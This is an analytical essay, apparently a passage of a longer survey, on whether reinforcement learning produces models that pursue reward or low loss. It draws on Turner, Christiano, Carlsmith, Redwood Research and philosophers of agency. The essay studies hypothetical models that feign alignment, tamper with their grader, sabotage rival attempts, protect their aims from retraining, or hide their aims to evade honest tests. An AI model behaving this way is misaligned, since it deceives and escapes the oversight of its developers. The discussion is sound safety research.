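### A simple training rule can produce a planner

In 2023 Turner added a note to *Reward is not the optimization target*, limiting the paper's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods. Model-free methods make actions that scored well more likely, without predicting their results, whereas model-based methods predict the results of possible actions and choose the one that looks best.

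Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, argued in a reply to the question *When is reward ever the optimization target* that calling a training rule "model-free" does not settle what kind of algorithm the trained network runs. A model-free rule can produce a network that runs a model-based algorithm internally. Researchers call such a network a learned optimiser.

Branwen's example is a machine with two levers, of which only the left gives a reward. A simple network with no inputs trains on it with REINFORCE, an early policy-gradient method, and learns to always pull the left lever. If the experimenters then freeze the weights and swap the levers, the network keeps pulling left forever. Even if training resumes, it unlearns the old behaviour slowly.

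A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can be trained by the same rule, with its past rewards as an input and the levers swapping from time to time. Even with its weights frozen, this network responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever a few times and then abruptly changing to the other. In effect, it has learned to estimate the probability that a swap has happened.

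Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. If they have swapped, a failure on the favoured lever is four times as likely, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. The probability of a swap is 39% after three failures in a row and 72% after four, so the best policy is to switch after the fourth. REINFORCE can train a network whose behaviour matches this calculation, although the algorithm itself does not include it.

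Branwen concludes that a training rule that does not plan for reward can still produce a system that does, much as evolution, which cannot plan, produced people who can. This refutes any argument that a trained model does not pursue reward simply because its training rule is model-free.

But the example is weaker evidence that the network wants reward. Branwen also points out that learning can go from planning to habit. Once a planner has solved the lever problem, a rule as simple as "if recent rewards add up to more than 5, repeat the last choice, otherwise switch" could replace it, and the two might look the same from the outside. A commenter on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post about similar networks, argued that any intelligent policy must be able to learn while it runs, so seeing one do so is almost no evidence that its weights encode a search algorithm.

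The search is easier to find when engineers build it themselves. During a game, the Go program AlphaGo looks ahead by repeatedly choosing the move with the highest estimated value plus a bonus for exploration. According to Branwen, Go and chess programs of this type give up territory or pieces when they are ahead to make the win safer, because a win earns the same reward whatever the margin. Turner replied that a system can learn to evaluate positions from a reward signal without caring about that signal. Both points seem right. The program searches for wins, but only on a simulated board that contains no computer to tamper with. This is Cohen's chess case, in which assumption 3 fails.

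Branwen's argument supports the pessimist's conclusion only if a real model also has some information about its reward, plans with that information, and can include actions that affect the grader in its plans. The recurrent network has the information only because the experimenters gave it the rewards as an input, which standard training does not do.

### A good score as a means to something else

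The claim that a model might seek reward instrumentally, only to protect some other aim from retraining, needs a separate argument. Hubinger and colleagues made this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), where they called the behaviour "deceptive alignment", and Carlsmith examined it at length in *Scheming AIs* (2023).

The model can work out what its graders want, as an employee does before a performance review, so this argument does not require it to find reward attractive or to receive reward as an input. The argument applies to almost any long-term aim, and Cotra's essay claims that even a benevolent model would have to pursue reward. If graders sometimes reward flattery or concealment, a model that was always honest would lose reward, and training would push it away from honesty. The essay's hypothetical model could score the same in the lab whether it wanted to help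 humanity or wanted something quite different.

Ngo thought models were more likely to seek reward as a strategy than to develop a lasting desire for reward itself. A model can adopt the strategy as soon as it understands how its reward works, whereas its ultimate aims should be slower to change.

Redwood Research gives a reason to doubt that a model would keep seeking a good score only as a means to another aim. Such a model's reasoning includes a step like "seek a good score only because it serves my aim, and stop if it doesn't". During training a good score always serves the aim, so the second half of that step never affects what the model does. The model may lose the unused part of its reasoning and continue to seek good scores without the original reason.

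Carlsmith also questioned whether scoring well would keep training from changing a model's aim. As long as some attempts at a task score better than others, training keeps changing the weights, and it may change the aim too.

So the route requires the model to acquire an aim that extends beyond the current episode, and to understand its own situation, before training has settled its motives in some other way. The aim then has to persist through the rest of training.

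### Reward, reinforcement or deployment

If training favours models that pursue their own selection, reward is only one thing they might pursue. Redwood Research calls all such models "fitness-seekers", by analogy with fitness in evolution, and describes three main types.

The classic reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current episode. An episode is all the actions that share a reward, and it need not match one conversation. For example, if developers reward a model separately for checking its own work and confessing to any cheating, the check is a new episode. A reward-seeker could cheat in the first episode and then confess in the second to get the second reward.

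Another type wants the strongest reinforcement for the single action it is taking. In the basic form of policy-gradient training, the quantity that reinforces an action at step t is the return, the sum of the rewards from that step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here r is the reward at each step, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of the episode. In that case, if γ is 1, every action has the same return, and this type behaves exactly like the classic one. The two types can behave differently when developers score steps separately. A model that cares only about its current action might take a step that scores well by itself but spoils the rest of the episode. It should also find it harder to seize control of its grader, since that would normally take many coordinated actions.

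The remaining type wants to be the model that ends up in use, and will give up reward to get there. Training could favour this type because many training programs cap how much a single update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point extra return adds nothing to the update. Suppose the cap takes effect at a return of 5, and a model can choose between a certain return of 5 and a 10% chance of 100. The gamble has an expected return of 10, but after the cap it is worth only 0.5 on average, so training favours a model that takes the certain 5. A model that cared about its influence on later behaviour would take the 5, while one that cared about expected return would gamble.

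The essay's appendix adds a variant in which attempts compete. When training compares attempts at the same task, as in the earlier bug-fixing example, a successful attempt gets a Ψ of zero if all the others succeed too. A model that could sabotage the other attempts would therefore gain from doing so.

These differences affect which models a test can detect. Redwood Research proposes "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer a model full control of its weights and training inside an isolated computer, then see whether it sets its own reward to the maximum. A classic reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then not release it, while a model that wants to be deployed should refuse. If developers keep retraining until no model accepts, they may be selecting for models that hide their aims, or for reward-seekers that no longer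 believe the offer.

The essay itself gives the best objection to treating any of these types as a forecast, which is that a patchwork of ordinary motives could score just as well. Real models would probably have mixtures of motives. It is also unclear what "reward on this episode" would mean for a system that controlled its own reward process, so a model that reflected on such an aim might abandon it. The argument holds only if selection is strong enough to push a model close to its highest possible score, and if training favours one simple aim over the patchwork for some reason other than the score.

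## The view that training only selects models that score well

Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* is the best-known case against expecting models to want reward. Turner argued that reward changes how a model thinks and acts, and that the resulting motives depend on what the model was already computing. A desire for reward is one possible result, but Turner saw no reason to treat it as the default.

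### What reward strengthens

Turner's first example is a person eating pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the person's brain, and the brain strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the reward. These might include thoughts about seeing friends or the shop being close by, and the decision to get out a wallet at the till. None of these is about reward, so the person becomes keener on going out for pizza without caring more about reward. But if the person had been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the brain would have strengthened that thought too, and the person would have moved slightly towards seeking reward for its own sake.

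Turner then imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button each time the robot puts rubbish in a bin. While the robot works, its network processes images of rubbish and bins, so each press strengthens rules such as "if there is rubbish ahead, pick it up". Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would make the robot more likely to press it again, but the robot has never learned to choose actions for that effect, so Turner asks why it would bother. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner led to the essay, remarked that the robot might want control of the button anyway, to stop people from changing its aims. The robot would then be protecting its aims rather than seeking reward.

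The robot may have had some thoughts about reward early on, which training then strengthened. Turner answers that if the training room had blue walls, the robot might equally have had thoughts about blue walls. Nobody expects it to end up caring about the walls, so anyone who expects it to care about reward needs a reason to treat reward differently. Christiano's argument about grading mistakes is such a reason, because a model can raise its score by attending to the grader but not by attending to the walls.

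The essay originally said that reward strengthens whatever computations came before it. Turner corrected this in November 2022, because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general. A small example shows why. Suppose the robot picks up an object with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Here x₁ is 1 when there is rubbish in view, and x₂ is 1 when the network represents the fact that picking the object up would score well. At the start w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 0, so the second signal does not influence the robot's behaviour. With both signals on, the robot picks up the object with probability 73%. If it does and gets a reward of 1, an update with a step size of 1 adds 0.27 to both weights, so the second signal will influence the next decision. If the network had not computed that signal, x₂ would have been 0 and w₂ would not have changed.

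So the update depends on what the network is already computing, as Turner argued, but a computation can gain influence even if it didn't contribute to the action. The corrected claim is therefore less reassuring than the original, because a model that represents its score but acts for other reasons could come to act on the score.

Gradient descent can also build new representations. Christiano asked why Turner wasn't surprised that GPT-3 learned to process the meanings of words, since its training must have started with no such processing to strengthen. Turner replied that training builds the features a model needs to tell good actions from bad ones. To learn to leave a maze, a network has to distinguish exits from walls, but it does not have to represent the memory register that holds its reward. This is a good reply as long as the network gets the reward when, and only when, it reaches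 the exit.

### Selecting for whatever goes with reward

Turner agrees that training selects for high reward, but disputes the objection that it should therefore produce models that pursue high reward. If an agent gets a reward only when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the goal. The CoinRun agent that ran to the right-hand end is a real example.

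Ringer says CoinRun was confusing at first. The agent seemed to want the coin during training, and something else once the experimenters moved it. If training only selects models that score well, the agent need not have changed, because it may have been heading for the right-hand end of the level all along.

In *Models Don't "Get Reward"*, Ringer applies the same idea to the common argument that, because people reward what they approve of and can be fooled, models will fool them to get more reward. Ringer thinks this argument conflates two ways things could go wrong. People might approve of a misleading answer by mistake, which makes misleading answers more likely even if the model has no goal. Or training might produce a model with an internal goal closely correlated with approval, and the model might then deceive people in pursuit of that goal. The second route requires training to produce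 a goal-directed model, which the usual argument assumes will happen. After separating the two, Ringer still thought that models could play along with their training to score well, but no longer thought it certain.

Ringer goes too far, though, in saying that because the model never sees the reward, a learned goal obviously won't be "get more reward". People want things they will never see, such as a good life for their great-grandchildren. To want something, a system needs some representation of it, and a language model can get a representation of reward from its training text.

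Reinforcement learning also has convergence theorems, which prove that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest possible reward. One such algorithm, value iteration, keeps a table of each situation's value and repeatedly updates each entry from its neighbours. If a reward of 100 lies one step away, and each further step reduces its value by a tenth, situations two and three steps away end up worth 90 and 81. Given enough updates, the reward affects the agent's choices however far away it is. Turner points out that if this applied to people, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would force everyone to travel there and take it.

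The theorems assume that the algorithm takes every situation into account, but real agents try only a tiny fraction of what they could do. Suppose a game-playing agent could get an enormous reward for a particular sequence of 300 moves, and has a one in two chance of making each move correctly. It would find the sequence about once in 2 × 10⁹⁰ attempts, so in practice training would never reinforce that sequence.

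Christiano did not think this helped much, because a model does not need such luck to meet cases where the reward and the task differ. Steve Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that the two might still match in the first few episodes, and that an agent could come out of those wanting the task, the reward or both. An agent that wanted the task and understood its situation might avoid experiences that would change what it wanted. Lukas Finnveden found that plausible if the reward and the task diverged only when the agent seized control of its grader, but less plausible if they were always slightly different. With human graders, for instance, a model might almost always do a little better by working out what the grader would rate most highly. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on how often the two diverge, because an agent that can avoid one spectacular exploit can hardly avoid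 small grading errors that occur throughout its training.

Turner's strongest version of the avoidance argument concerns an agent that has always received a reward of 1 for getting raspberries. It can now get a blueberry with a reward of 100. If it understands its training, it can predict that taking the blueberry would train it to seek blueberries, and that it would then collect fewer raspberries. So it leaves the blueberry alone. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to predict these updates could also predict the reward, and would go for it. That follows if the agent plans for reward, but Turner's agent plans for raspberries. The example shows that a model could protect an existing aim from training, but not that models acquire such aims early enough, or understand their training well enough, for this to be common.

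*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* proposes replacing Turner's claim with a narrower one, that current reinforcement learning does not necessarily produce a system that acts to maximise its reward function. Byrnes also wanted "won't" changed to "won't necessarily". The arguments about red objects and exploration establish the narrower claim. Turner's further claim, that reward will not be a trained agent's main motive, is a forecast and needs more support.

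### The comparison with evolution

Turner's shortest answer to the selection objection is that evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce creatures that aim to pass on their genes. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) had made a similar point about biology in *The Past Explains the Present*, criticising colleagues who described animals as striving to maximise their fitness (roughly, their success in passing on genes). Natural selection built an animal's traits from what worked for its ancestors, so the effects of those traits today cannot explain why the animal has them. Those effects will be useful only so far as the present resembles the past. A taste for sugar and fat helped people survive when food was scarce, but it now leads some people to buy chocolate they would be healthier without.

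Tooby and Cosmides thought the mistake was tempting because feedback in evolution looks a bit like the pursuit of a goal. They accepted that animals have goals, in that some mechanisms in the mind steer behaviour towards a state the mind represents. But selection produces such a mechanism because it worked, and the state it represents need not be fitness.

One critic compared this to saying that the chess computer Deep Blue doesn't try to win because it only executes instructions, when executing instructions is how it tries to win. The critic is right that a system that only runs what selection gave it may still have goals. But Deep Blue finds winning moves in positions nobody prepared it for, while most people offered an easy new way to have many more descendants, such as donating sperm, don't take it.

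Kaj Sotala also disputes the comparison, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*. Suppose a breeder prefers pale moths and lets more of them breed. In Sotala's worked example, each copy of the gene variant for paleness leaves 45 copies in the next generation, and each copy of the variant for darkness leaves 32.5. Those figures are the variants' fitness. But the breeder was selecting for paleness, and whichever colour the breeder preferred would have had the higher fitness. On this view, evolution selected people for particular traits rather than for fitness itself. Those traits include wanting sex, wanting children and wanting to look after them, and most people still have all three.

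Sotala concludes that evolution is, if anything, weak evidence that a trained system will keep pursuing what its trainers selected for, especially if they keep the criterion fixed, since it keeps changing in evolution. This weakens the popular argument that contraception shows how easily training goes wrong, but it has little effect on Turner's argument. If reward is like fitness, it measures how strongly training favours traits such as putting rubbish in bins. The criterion also isn't very fixed for a language model that trains on thousands of tasks, because what scores well varies between tasks.

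One counterexample was enough for Turner to refute the rule that selecting for something always produces a system that pursues it, but it is weak evidence of how often the rule fails. Turner later called evolution a loose analogy and argued that how people learn within their own lifetimes is better evidence. That evidence is mixed. People care about their friends and their dogs, and most don't devote their lives to stimulating their brain's reward system. But Turner also guessed that most people would choose the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. Christiano gave human learning less weight because brains seem to do much besides reinforcement learning.

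### Why the loss stops falling

The arithmetic of gradient descent explains why a loss levels off after a steep drop, without assuming that the model wanted a low loss and got it. In the earlier one-weight model, the slope approaches zero as w approaches 3, so the model settles, meaning that the updates shrink until they hardly change w. The model multiplies its input by w throughout, and no part of it detects that the updates have become small. *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-convex Path* (2019) reports the same pattern in image classifiers, whose weights changed very slowly once the training loss was near zero.

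A model can also settle at a loss well above zero. In the earlier coin-toss example, suppose the model gives "heads" a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The slope of the average loss with respect to w is p minus the share of tosses that came up heads. If half did, the slope is zero at p = 0.5, where the loss is 0.69. Each heads still pushes w up and each tails pushes it down by the same amount, so the pushes cancel. *Training Dynamics Underlying Language Model Scaling Laws* (2025) links the slowdown in language-model training to a conflict of this kind, in which improving on some examples makes the model worse on others.

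Training programs usually estimate the slope from a small batch of examples, so the pushes rarely cancel exactly. If a batch contains six heads and four tails, the slope at p = 0.5 is −0.1, and the update moves w away from its best value. The next batch may move it back. *On the generalization of learning algorithms that do not converge* (Chandramoorthy, Loukas and colleagues, 2022) notes that the weights of real networks often keep oscillating for as long as training runs.

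Large networks may not be near a minimum. *Reevaluating Theoretical Analysis Methods for Optimization in Deep Learning* (2024) tracked the overall size of the gradient during several training runs. The gradient shrank for a small image classifier and for the language model BERT, as the simple account predicts. It hardly shrank for GPT-2, and it grew for a classifier trained on the large ImageNet collection, even though both models were still improving.

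In such cases the weights stop changing because the developers stop changing them. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes training language models with a constant step size for a long stretch and then reducing it to zero, over 100,000 steps for one of the models. When the step size is zero, the weights don't change, however steep the slope is. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), the researchers cut the step size to zero over 200 steps once the loss on held-out data had improved by less than 0.005 in five evaluations running. This standard for "good enough" belongs to the training procedure, and the model plays no part in applying it.

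### Minimisers and satisficers

A model could in principle have its own standard for its loss. It could be a satisficer, which aims for a result that is good enough and then stops trying to improve it, or a minimiser, which always wants a lower loss. Both could produce the same training curve as a model with no loss target, because the training program changes the weights of all three in the same way.

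To tell them apart, developers would have to freeze the weights and give the model some influence over its loss. For example, they could show the model its recent average loss and let it request a hint, without penalty, before each prediction. They could then vary the loss they show, and later replace the hints with useless ones and tell the model they have done this.

| System | Recent loss 2.5 | Recent loss 1.5 | Hints become useless |
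|---|---|---|---|
| Minimiser | Requests hints | Requests hints | Stops |
| Satisficer with a target of 2.0 | Requests hints | Does without | Stops |
| No loss target, but a habit of requesting hints | Requests hints | Requests hints | Carries on |

The two middle columns distinguish the satisficer from the minimiser, and the last distinguishes the minimiser from the model with a habit. A satisficer that doubted the reading might keep requesting hints to be safe, so the developers should also test readings far below any likely target. Even a clear result wouldn't distinguish a minimiser from a model that wants to give users accurate answers, since both would request useful hints and ignore useless ones. To tell these two apart, the developers could offer a change that lowers the recorded loss without improving any prediction, like the edit to the loss log described earlier.

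### What Turner withdrew

Turner's 2022 case relied partly on timing. Turner reasoned that for reward to become a system's main motive, the system would have to start seeking it early in reinforcement learning, before other motives were established. But the system would not yet know what reward was. People seem to fit this pattern, since they come to love their friends and hobbies long before they hear about the brain's reward system.

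Turner has since withdrawn this argument for language models, which know the concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins. If the robot in the example also started with that concept, x₂ would be available from the first episode, and training could start increasing w₂ immediately. Turner blamed the mistake on thinking mostly about robots that learn from scratch and not yet understanding language models well. Turner had acknowledged in the 2022 essay that it did not analyse reinforcement learning on pretrained language models.

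Turner has two other reasons for now considering reward-seeking more likely than in 2022. First, language models are trained on text that says clever AI systems chase reward, and they may imitate this stereotype. Second, they have turned out to be easier to steer than Turner expected, so a developer who wanted a reward-seeker could probably make one, perhaps just by telling the model to maximise reward. Turner still expects that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce one spontaneously, and has published testable predictions to that effect.

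The withdrawal doesn't affect the argument about red objects, but Turner can no longer say that the desire for reward develops too late to compete.

### Predicting behaviour from low loss

Christiano had a more general objection, which doesn't depend on whether models want anything. If gradient descent selects a model for low loss across a wide range of situations, there is some reason to expect the model to get low loss in other situations too. Developers can also worry less about bad behaviour that would get a high loss, and concentrate on cases where gradient descent gets stuck or where the behaviour does serious damage before training corrects it.

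Statistics supports part of this. If a model makes no mistakes on 3,000 randomly chosen examples it did not train on, developers can be about 95% confident that its error rate on examples of that kind is below 0.1%. A model with a higher error rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The calculation applies only to examples drawn in the same way. The CoinRun agent could have passed any number of levels with the coin at the right-hand end, and would still have missed the coin when it was elsewhere. For new kinds of situation, Christiano's expectation depends on the training data being varied enough, which is why he called it a prima facie reason.

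Christiano suggested a way to turn the expectation into predictions about language models. He would assume that GPT-3 knows certain facts and can reason in certain ways. He would then predict that its output for a new prompt will be the best guess at the next word, given those facts and abilities, if the prompt came from the training data. For Kokotajlo's news story dated March 2031, the prediction depends on what usually follows such an opening in text written by 2020, which is more likely to be fiction than accurate news. In Christiano's experience the method worked well, and a closer look at the training data explained many of its apparent failures. He thought that anyone who preferred to reason about which computations training strengthens should show that this predicts existing models at least as well.

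That is a reasonable demand, and Turner's approach has more trouble meeting it, because it is much harder to say beforehand that training will strengthen "move right" than to say so afterwards. But Christiano's method predicts a model's outputs without explaining them, and it predicts the same outputs for a model that wants accurate predictions as for one that wants nothing.

Christiano agreed with Turner that gradient descent doesn't generally find the best possible policy, and that learned policies probably can't be described purely as optimising anything. He also thought that a model trained to imitate examples would not be selected for tampering with the computer that calculates its loss, since tampering would not make its imitations better. But he did not accept that reward-seeking is unlikely when a model's actions affect its own reward. He thought gradient descent could plausibly find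 a system that reasons explicitly about how to get a low loss, and just as plausibly one that doesn't pursue goals at all, so he wanted safety methods that would work in either case.

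## What it takes to have a goal, and whether low loss is enough

Low loss is a fact about a model's outputs. It shows that the model has the goal of minimising loss only if producing the right outputs is enough to have a goal. Philosophers and AI researchers have proposed several accounts of what a goal is, and whether the same model has this goal depends on which account is used.

### The bottle cap

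Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* argues against saying that a system optimises for a quantity whenever that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system did not exist or did something random. The paper uses an example from Abram Demski, another AI researcher. Far more water stays in a bottle with a cap screwed on than in one whose cap is missing or has a hole in it, so by this definition the cap is optimising for water in the bottle. But the cap is just a rigid object, and its designer was the one who wanted to keep the water in.

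Filan's other example, a liver, is harder to dismiss because it is much more complicated than a cap. Livers don't optimise for money, even though Filan would earn nothing without a working one and it is hard to think of any change to it that would greatly increase Filan's bank balance.

Every well-trained model optimises for low loss by the same definition that makes the cap an optimiser. A language model with random weights spreads its probability roughly evenly over its vocabulary, so with 50,000 tokens its loss is about ln 50,000, or 10.8. Suppose training brings that down to 3. The model now meets the definition, but the comparison with random weights shows only that training worked.

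Some readers suggested calling the bottle cap "downstream from an optimiser". Filan replied that this is too loose, because the liver would also count as downstream from an optimiser of Filan's income. The phrase is accurate for a trained model, but everyone already agrees that the model is downstream from gradient descent and that gradient descent lowers the loss, so it doesn't help decide whether the model itself wants to lower the loss.

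The definition can also miss goals that are there. In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Filan imagines playing Go and thinking hard about how to win. Unknown to Filan, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind, ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing badly. Removing Filan would make a win more likely, even though Filan is trying to win. A commenter added the case of Alice, who loves paintings and presses a button because of excellent evidence that it creates them, when it actually destroys them. Anyone who inferred Alice's goal from the results would conclude that Alice wants to destroy paintings.

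Like Alice, a model could want a low loss and have a high one, because it was wrong about the next word or about how the training program scored its predictions. So low loss is not necessary for wanting low loss, whatever the other accounts imply about whether it is sufficient.

### Treating a system as if it had a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that people may attribute goals to a system when doing so helps them predict what it will do, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, a chess program's next move is much easier to predict by assuming that the program is trying to win than by tracing the electrical signals in the computer.

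The stance doesn't help predict what the bottle cap does, because "a rigid object of this shape" already predicts all of it. It doesn't help with the one-weight model either, because "multiply by 2.92" gives the model's exact output for any input, while "it wants a low squared error" gives a slightly wrong answer for x = 2 and no answer for x = 5, where no loss is defined.

The intentional stance works much better for a large language model. Nobody can predict the model's output by working through billions of multiplications by hand, but we can often predict it with Christiano's method, which is to assume that the model will make the best guess it can with what it knows. If Dennett is right, that is a reason to say that the model has the goal of predicting text accurately, at least on text like its training data. Of the accounts considered here, Dennett's comes closest to making low loss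 enough for having a goal.

But "the model is trying to write what this author would write next" predicts the same outputs as "the model is trying to get a low loss", and the stance gives no reason to choose between them unless they predict different outputs in some situation.

Filan makes a different objection, that the definition fails for anyone who has the program and can compute what it will do. A defender of Dennett could reply that assuming a goal would still be the quicker way to predict a chess program. That seems right, but then whether the program has a goal depends partly on what is convenient for the observer. Filan thinks agency is a fact about how a system works, and wants a definition that developers could check from the algorithm before running it.

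### Any behaviour maximises something

Without Dennett's requirement that attributing a goal to a system should help predict its behaviour, every system would count as having goals, as a dispute about "coherence arguments" showed. These arguments concern agents with inconsistent preferences, such as one that has an apple and will pay a cent to swap it for a cherry, another cent to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. It ends up with the apple it started with and three cents less. Agents that avoid all such traps behave as if they were maximising the expected value of some utility function, a rule that scores outcomes. Some people concluded from this that advanced AI systems would pursue goals.

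Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that this does not follow. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* reconstructs his argument in two steps. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed, so maximising some utility function does not make a system goal-directed. The first step is easy to prove. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, the utility function can give its highest score to whatever the agent did. Even the agent that lost three cents is a perfect maximiser if its utility function ranks going round in that circle above everything else.

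We can give even an untrained network zero loss by choosing a dataset to fit it. Suppose we record the most probable next token of a network with random weights for each of a million prompts, and treat those tokens as the correct answers. If loss is the share of tokens that the network gets wrong, its loss on this dataset is zero. But nobody would say that the network wanted to match those tokens.

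Every network minimises some loss, so saying that a network does this is informative only if the loss is fixed beforehand. Training loss meets this condition because developers choose it before training starts. Very few settings of the weights score well on it, so a low value can't be a coincidence. But gradient descent fully explains the low value, whether or not the model has goals.

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied to Shah that these arguments still show a pressure towards goals. Other critics pointed out that reinforcement learning would soon eliminate a preference for going round in circles, because circles waste reward. This is a good reply for agents trained with rewards for outcomes, but the pressure then comes from the reward. A model that predicts a fixed text has no outcomes to bring about beyond its predictions.

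### A function is not yet a desire

Biologists say that hearts are for pumping blood, although hearts don't want anything. On a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology, a part's function is whatever natural selection kept it for. The philosopher Nicholas Shea argues that learning from feedback can also create functions, and Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, applies this idea to machine learning. Gradient descent keeps combinations of weights that lower the loss and changes those that don't. On this account, a trained language model has the function of predicting text, and it performs that function badly if it gives a 90% probability to a word that rarely comes next.

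This is a real standard that comes from the model's history rather than from an observer's convenience, but it falls short of a desire. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood, but nothing in it is working towards that result. A desire has to affect what its owner does, and usually leads the owner to try another way when the first one fails.

Butlin distinguishes having a goal from having a function by the kind of learning that produced the system. AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012, learned to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Its answer for one picture had no effect on which picture came next, so it could only learn the best answer to each picture separately. DQN, a system that learned to play Atari video games, had to learn which actions would lead to good positions later.

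DQN's learning rule passes value back from later positions to earlier ones, much as value iteration does. Suppose move A scores 1 point and ends the game, while move B scores nothing but leads to a position where another move scores 10. The system learns to choose B over A because B makes the 10-point move available.

For Butlin, a system is an agent with goals if it learned to select its outputs through a process that is sensitive to this kind of usefulness. AlexNet doesn't meet this condition, and neither does a language model trained only to predict the next word. The language model's predictions never change the text that comes next during training, so it can't have learned to choose one word for the sake of a later one. This is easy to miss because the model's own words do become part of its input when it is used.

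Chat models also trained with reinforcement learning seem to meet Butlin's condition, because each word in a reply affects the words after it and the reward depends on the whole reply.

That does not settle what their goals are. The CoinRun agent's history, for example, is equally consistent with the goals of reaching the coin, reaching the right-hand end and getting the reward. Butlin's emphasis on history also leads to the odd conclusion that if developers used ordinary supervised learning to copy a reinforcement-learning agent's behaviour perfectly, the copy would not be an agent. This distinction is of little use for predicting what a system will do next, because the two systems would always behave alike.

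Butlin's later article, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, describes a stronger kind of agency than the minimal kind that systems like DQN have. Systems that use a model of their environment to search ahead may be able to act for reasons.

### A job rather than a species

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar distinction in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026). He argues against people who dismiss language models as "just" next-token predictors, but his argument also counts against the idea that the models must care about prediction.

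According to a popular theory in neuroscience, the brain learns largely by predicting what it will sense next. Alexander suggests that children learn to add partly because adding correctly predicts what a teacher will say after "three plus three is". This learning rule explains why a person can add, but someone doing a sum thinks about carrying the one, not about predicting anything.

Alexander's example from AI is an Anthropic study of how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the number of characters it has written on the current line in a spiral-shaped pattern of internal activity, and rotates this pattern to compare the count with the line's width. This is literally next-token prediction, but the quantities the researchers found describe the text rather than the loss.

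This is good evidence that a network can predict well without thinking about prediction. It can't show that no network ever represents its own accuracy, because researchers who learn how a model does one small task learn little about everything else it does. Having the job of predicting also doesn't rule out caring about predicting well, just as some accountants care about whether the books balance.

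### Whether animals aim at reward

The same question arises for reward, and philosophers have begun to ask it about animals. In reinforcement learning theory, a single number is used to update the agent and also defines what the agent is supposed to maximise. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that in animals, the signal that updates the animal is separate from what the animal is supposed to maximise.

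Suppose a mouse hears a sound and then finds cheese, which triggers a reward signal of 1 in its brain. If the mouse expected no reward, the prediction error is also 1, and the brain raises its estimate of how good the sound is. If the mouse aimed at the signal itself, its best possible life would be to spend all day pressing a button that triggered the signal. But people regard such behaviour as a disorder, and can often resist it when they think about it. If the mouse instead aims only at goals it has acquired, we have to explain how it acquired them without already aiming at something.

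The proposal is that reward signals are evidence about how good things are. Light on the retina updates a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree. Similarly, a reward signal updates an estimate of value but is not itself the thing of value. A person who learns that a straight stick only looks bent in water stops trusting that impression, and an animal that knew its reward signal was artificial could discount it in the same way. The doctor with the thermometer in the reply to Cohen is in a similar position.

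If this is right, even creatures that receive reward signals need not want them. The theory may not carry over from animals to language models, though, because it assumes a mind that represents some underlying value and tries to estimate it, and the policy-gradient update does not require such a mind. De Font-Reaulx also points out that if the signal is systematically misleading, as when the real value is healthy eating but the signal tracks sugar, the agent's estimates won't converge on the true value. That resembles Christiano's worry about graders who make predictable mistakes.

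The "reward hypothesis" in reinforcement learning is that all goals can be well thought of as maximising the expected total of some reward. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports that this is true only under certain conditions. One is that the agent can rank every pair of outcomes, which fails for someone who finds justice and happiness impossible to compare. Even where the hypothesis holds, the fact that a designer can express a goal as a reward doesn't show that a system trained on that reward will acquire the goal.

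### Would the system have acted differently?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world in a different way. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water as well as any purpose-built plug, but it isn't an agent, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

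They illustrate this with a mouse standing on ice between two squares. It moves the way it chooses with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters change the setup so that the cheese is on the right with probability only 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese and knows about the change should go left. It should also go left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides opposite to the way it chose. If both change, it should go right. A mouse that has only a habit of going right will go right in every case.

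The bottle cap fails this test, since it would stay the same if the bottle's neck were wider. The factory would probably change the design, so the cap and its factory together pass. Kenton and colleagues say the same of thermostats. If a heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would not adapt, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

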